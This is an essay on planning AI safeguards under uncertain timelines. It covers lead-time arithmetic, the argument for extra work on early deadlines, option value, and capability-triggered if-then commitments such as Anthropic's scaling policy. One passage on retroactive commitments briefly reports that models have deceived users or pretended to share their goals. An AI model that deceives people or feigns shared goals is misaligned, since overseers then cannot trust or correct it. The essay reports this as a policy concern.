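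Even forecasters known for early dates are less certain than their reputation suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then, and his median was 2030. Ord converts this forecast into probabilities for American presidential terms: 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for later. A plan that works only in the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 per cent chance of failing.

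Officials who hear such a forecast may pick the date that suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, because they will probably agree only once the AI is arriving, when it is too late for anything but crude responses.

### Three safeguards and a 48-month limit

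Suppose someone will deploy a dangerous AI system within the next 48 months, and every moment is equally likely. Deployment here means the first use by anyone, including the developer. A company can build a filter for its hosted models in 2 months, a legislature can pass a narrow law in 12, and chipmakers can release chips with monitoring features in 36. The law has a 36/48, or 75 per cent, chance of passing in time, because deployment must fall in the last 36 of the 48 months.

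| Safeguard | Time needed | Chance of being in time, starting now | Chance, starting in six months | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2 months | 96% | 83% | 13% |
| Narrow law | 12 months | 75% | 62.5% | 17% |
| New chips | 36 months | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |

The delay lowers each safeguard's chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, which halves the chips' chance. If all three safeguards would do the same amount of good once finished, delaying any of them would lose the same amount of expected good. But the chips' chance is so low that they are worth considering only if they would do much more good than the filter. If they would do nearly four times as much, the two projects look equally worthwhile today, but delaying the chips loses nearly four times as much expected good as delaying the filter.

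The result is different if deployment has the same chance of happening every month, say 3 per cent, however long people have already waited. The filter, the law and the chips then have chances of 94, 69 and 33 per cent of being ready before deployment. A six-month delay lowers these to 78, 58 and 28 per cent, so each safeguard loses 17 per cent of its value. The loss is the same for all three because each needs six more months to pass without deployment, and the chance of that is 0.97⁶, or 83 per cent.

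Both results follow from one rule. If a safeguard is delayed by a month, the share of its value lost equals the chance that deployment comes in the month after the planned completion date, given that it has not happened by then. With the 48-month limit, that chance rises from 2 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after 36 months, because fewer months remain. If the monthly chance is constant, a month's delay loses the same share of value whatever the planned completion date.

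Kokotajlo's forecast falls between these cases. If the chance of the deadline arriving is constant within each presidential term, a month's delay reduces the value of a safeguard due in the current term by about 1.0 per cent, one due in the next term by 1.4 per cent, and one due in the term after that by 0.9 per cent. Whether slow projects lose the most value from delay therefore depends on when the deadline is likely to arrive.

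### Why an early deadline deserves extra work

The calculation so far leaves out how much other people will do. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that early deadlines deserve more work than their probability alone suggests. If the danger comes early, few people will have had time to prepare, probably far fewer than if it comes late, so each extra person makes a large difference.

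Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more researcher-year then raises that chance in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total work before the deadline.

Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2 years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving in 10, and the two dates call for different preparations. Researchers will put 10 researcher-years into the early problem before its deadline and 200 into the late one. Each doubling of the work on a problem adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it. The table shows what one extra researcher-year achieves.

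| Deadline | Total work | Gain if this is the real deadline | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | From 10 to 11 | 1.4 points | 20% | 0.28 points |
| 10 years | From 200 to 201 | 0.07 points | 80% | 0.06 points |

Extra work on the early problem is worth almost five times as much as extra work on the late one, although the early date is only a quarter as likely. As Cotton-Barratt warned, this depends on how quickly the benefit of extra work falls. If every researcher-year added the same amount, extra work on the late problem would be worth four times as much. If the benefit fell with the square root of the total, extra work on either problem would be worth about the same.

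His formula also allows for the fact that people see near problems more clearly. With S for AI that comes soon (within 20 years of 2015) and L for AI that comes later (in the following 50), the value of soon work relative to later work is:

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable. However, the estimates varied widely. The lowest multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153.

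A second version assumes that work attracts more work, as Ord's 2014 case for early recruitment did. The total then keeps growing until the deadline, and the value of an extra contribution depends on its size relative to the work done so far. The colleagues' median estimate was that the soon problem had received a third as much work as the later one. The relative value of work on the soon problem is then 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions and tentatively favoured more work on early dates.

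Forecasts have since moved towards those dates. If AI were as likely to come by 2035 as in the 50 years after, and the other medians had stayed the same, the first version would give 15 and the second 3. The other medians have surely changed too, since far more people now work on AI safety, but the case for preparing for early dates is probably stronger than it was in 2015.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid such work because it often looks foolish afterwards. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening will almost certainly seem to have wasted that time, even if preparing was the right decision.

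### Dividing the work

Ord agrees that people should hedge against early dates. He thinks governments do far too little of this but worries that AI safety specialists may do too much. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he adds that even a five-year project that loses half its expected value can be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. His examples include treaties, new research fields and senior careers in government.

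He therefore recommends a portfolio of interventions with different lead times. A town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption within a year, and it should also start on earthworks that would divert the lava if the eruption comes in ten years.

Others think specialists should give more weight to early dates. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that early scenarios are more dangerous and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI comes later. In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, another reader doubted that specialists currently hedge well, because research on problems other than alignment rarely explains how anyone would solve them in a short time.

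Greenblatt's point about usefulness is plausible for tests and monitoring, but quick fixes can also cause problems later. Some of the year 2000 repairs, for example, failed in 2020.

Another objection is that a portfolio divides effort among so many projects that none gets finished. Suppose a team has three safeguards to build, each of which needs 12 months of its full attention. If the team divides its time equally, it finishes all three in month 36 and has nothing before then. If it builds them one at a time, it has one after 12 months and two after 24. Dividing the time is worse for any deadline between months 12 and 36, and no better for any other.

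Ord argues that people should specialise, so that somebody covers each plausible period but no individual has to cover them all. This works for a field with hundreds of groups, provided someone notices when they have all chosen the same period. A small regulator with one team still has to choose, and should usually finish one project before starting the next, unless the work mostly involves waiting. For example, a team that has ordered a new chip can work on something else during the months it takes to manufacture.

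### Paying for the slow steps first

An organisation that cannot afford a whole safeguard, or doubts that it will need one, can pay for the slowest steps now and decide on the rest later. These steps, such as drafting a law, training inspectors and building a test laboratory, are often cheap compared with the full safeguard.

Suppose the chips in the 48-month example need 24 months of design and testing and then 12 months of production. A government that does nothing for two years and then learns that the danger is real cannot have them before month 60, which is too late. If it pays for the design during those two years, it can have them by month 36. If deployment hasn't happened by month 24, the chips then have an even chance of arriving in time.

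Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping such a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. In a simple example, clearing a forest now would earn its owner $10 million from farming over the next ten years and $50 million after that. Keeping the forest would earn nothing for ten years. After that, the forest would be worth $100 million if its plants contained a useful medicine and nothing if they did not, with a 50 per cent chance of each.

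Clearing the forest now is worth $60 million, and keeping it for ever is worth $50 million on average. The owner can also wait ten years and find out whether the medicine exists. If it does, the owner keeps the forest and has $100 million. If not, the owner clears it and earns $50 million. Waiting is therefore worth $75 million on average, and the option value is $15 million, the gain over clearing now. If the owner learned nothing in those ten years, waiting would be worth only $50 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that an investor's option to postpone building a factory has the same mathematical form as the forest owner's option to wait.

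People use this reasoning both for and against early regulation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely repeal rules, which is a reason to learn more before adopting them. In response to a similar argument about climate policy, the OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that damage builds up during the wait and may also be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and can eliminate the chance to act.

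Preparation reduces this conflict because it commits little money and saves time. Suppose an inspection service for AI companies costs $100 million and would prevent $600 million of harm if a certain danger is real. The government could spend $15 million on preparation, find out in two years whether the danger is real, and spend the other $85 million only if it is. The service would then start late and prevent $400 million of harm. If the government waited those two years without preparing, the service would come too late to prevent any harm. The table shows the average benefit minus the cost.

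| Decision now | Danger 20% likely | Danger 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole service | $20 million | $380 million |
| Prepare and decide in two years | $48 million | $237 million |
| Wait without preparing | $0 | $0 |

Preparation is the best choice when the danger is fairly unlikely, but the government should build the whole service at once if the danger is very likely. The government also has to keep paying to maintain preparations, because trained staff leave and drafts go out of date.

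### Commitments triggered by a capability

A company or government can tie that later decision to what AI can do instead of to a date. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if the safeguards are not ready. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect such a model next year can agree on the promise with people who never expect one, because the doubters expect it to require little more than testing.

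The trigger has to come early enough for the safeguards to be ready in time. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 64 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If testing takes 3 months and the safeguards take 12, work must begin 15 months ahead, when models can handle tasks of about 5 hours. If the length doubles every two months instead, work must begin when models can handle tasks of about 20 minutes. If a company has already done the slow steps and needs only 3 months for the rest, then at the original pace it can wait until models can handle tasks of about 23 hours. Preparation lets a company set a later trigger, which lowers the risk of acting on a false alarm.

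Measuring a capability is harder than this suggests. The most direct test of Karnofsky's example would be to see whether novices could make a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can ethically try that. Researchers can have people do similar laboratory work with harmless material, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests instead ask the model questions, which makes it easier to show that a model is far from dangerous than to show that it has become dangerous. A model may also do better with instructions or tools that the testers didn't try.

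Anthropic has run into this problem. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The promise led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025. But Anthropic (2026) found the capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

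In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and replaced many firm commitments with public goals. It said governments had moved slowly and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Critics can fairly reply that a promise does little if the company can withdraw it before keeping it becomes difficult. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, makes a related complaint. If people had written triggers in 2020, they might have included a model that deceives its users or pretends to share their goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued.

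Companies are still looking for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in post-training, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the loss limit while its models became much more capable.

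Evidence can remain ambiguous even when evaluators have closer access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of that evidence still had several plausible interpretations. A commitment can avoid part of this problem by taking effect as soon as tests can no longer rule a capability out, which is roughly how Anthropic acted in 2025. Better tests would help more, but Open Philanthropy, a funder, warned in early 2025 that tests were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected of them. This is another reason to start developing them early.

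### Common errors

People often make the mistake of counting a finished design as protection. A planner who counts only the 24 months of chip design will put the chance of being in time at 50 per cent, when it is actually 25 per cent, or lower if buyers need more time to install the chips.

The opposite error is to treat a missed deadline as a total loss, as the 48-month example did for simplicity. If chips that arrive after deployment still do 40 per cent as much good, starting now achieves 55 per cent of their full value on average, and starting in six months achieves 47.5 per cent. The delay therefore reduces the average value by 14 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent it would if late chips were worthless.

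Planners also ignore partial results. Suppose a third of the benefit comes after 12 months, from a software update that checks where existing chips are, another third after 24 months and the rest after 36. Even if benefits that arrive after the deadline are worthless, the project achieves 50 per cent of its full value on average, twice as much as when everything arrives at the end. A six-month delay would cut that average by a quarter. Chipmakers could get much of this advantage by releasing the update before the new hardware is ready.
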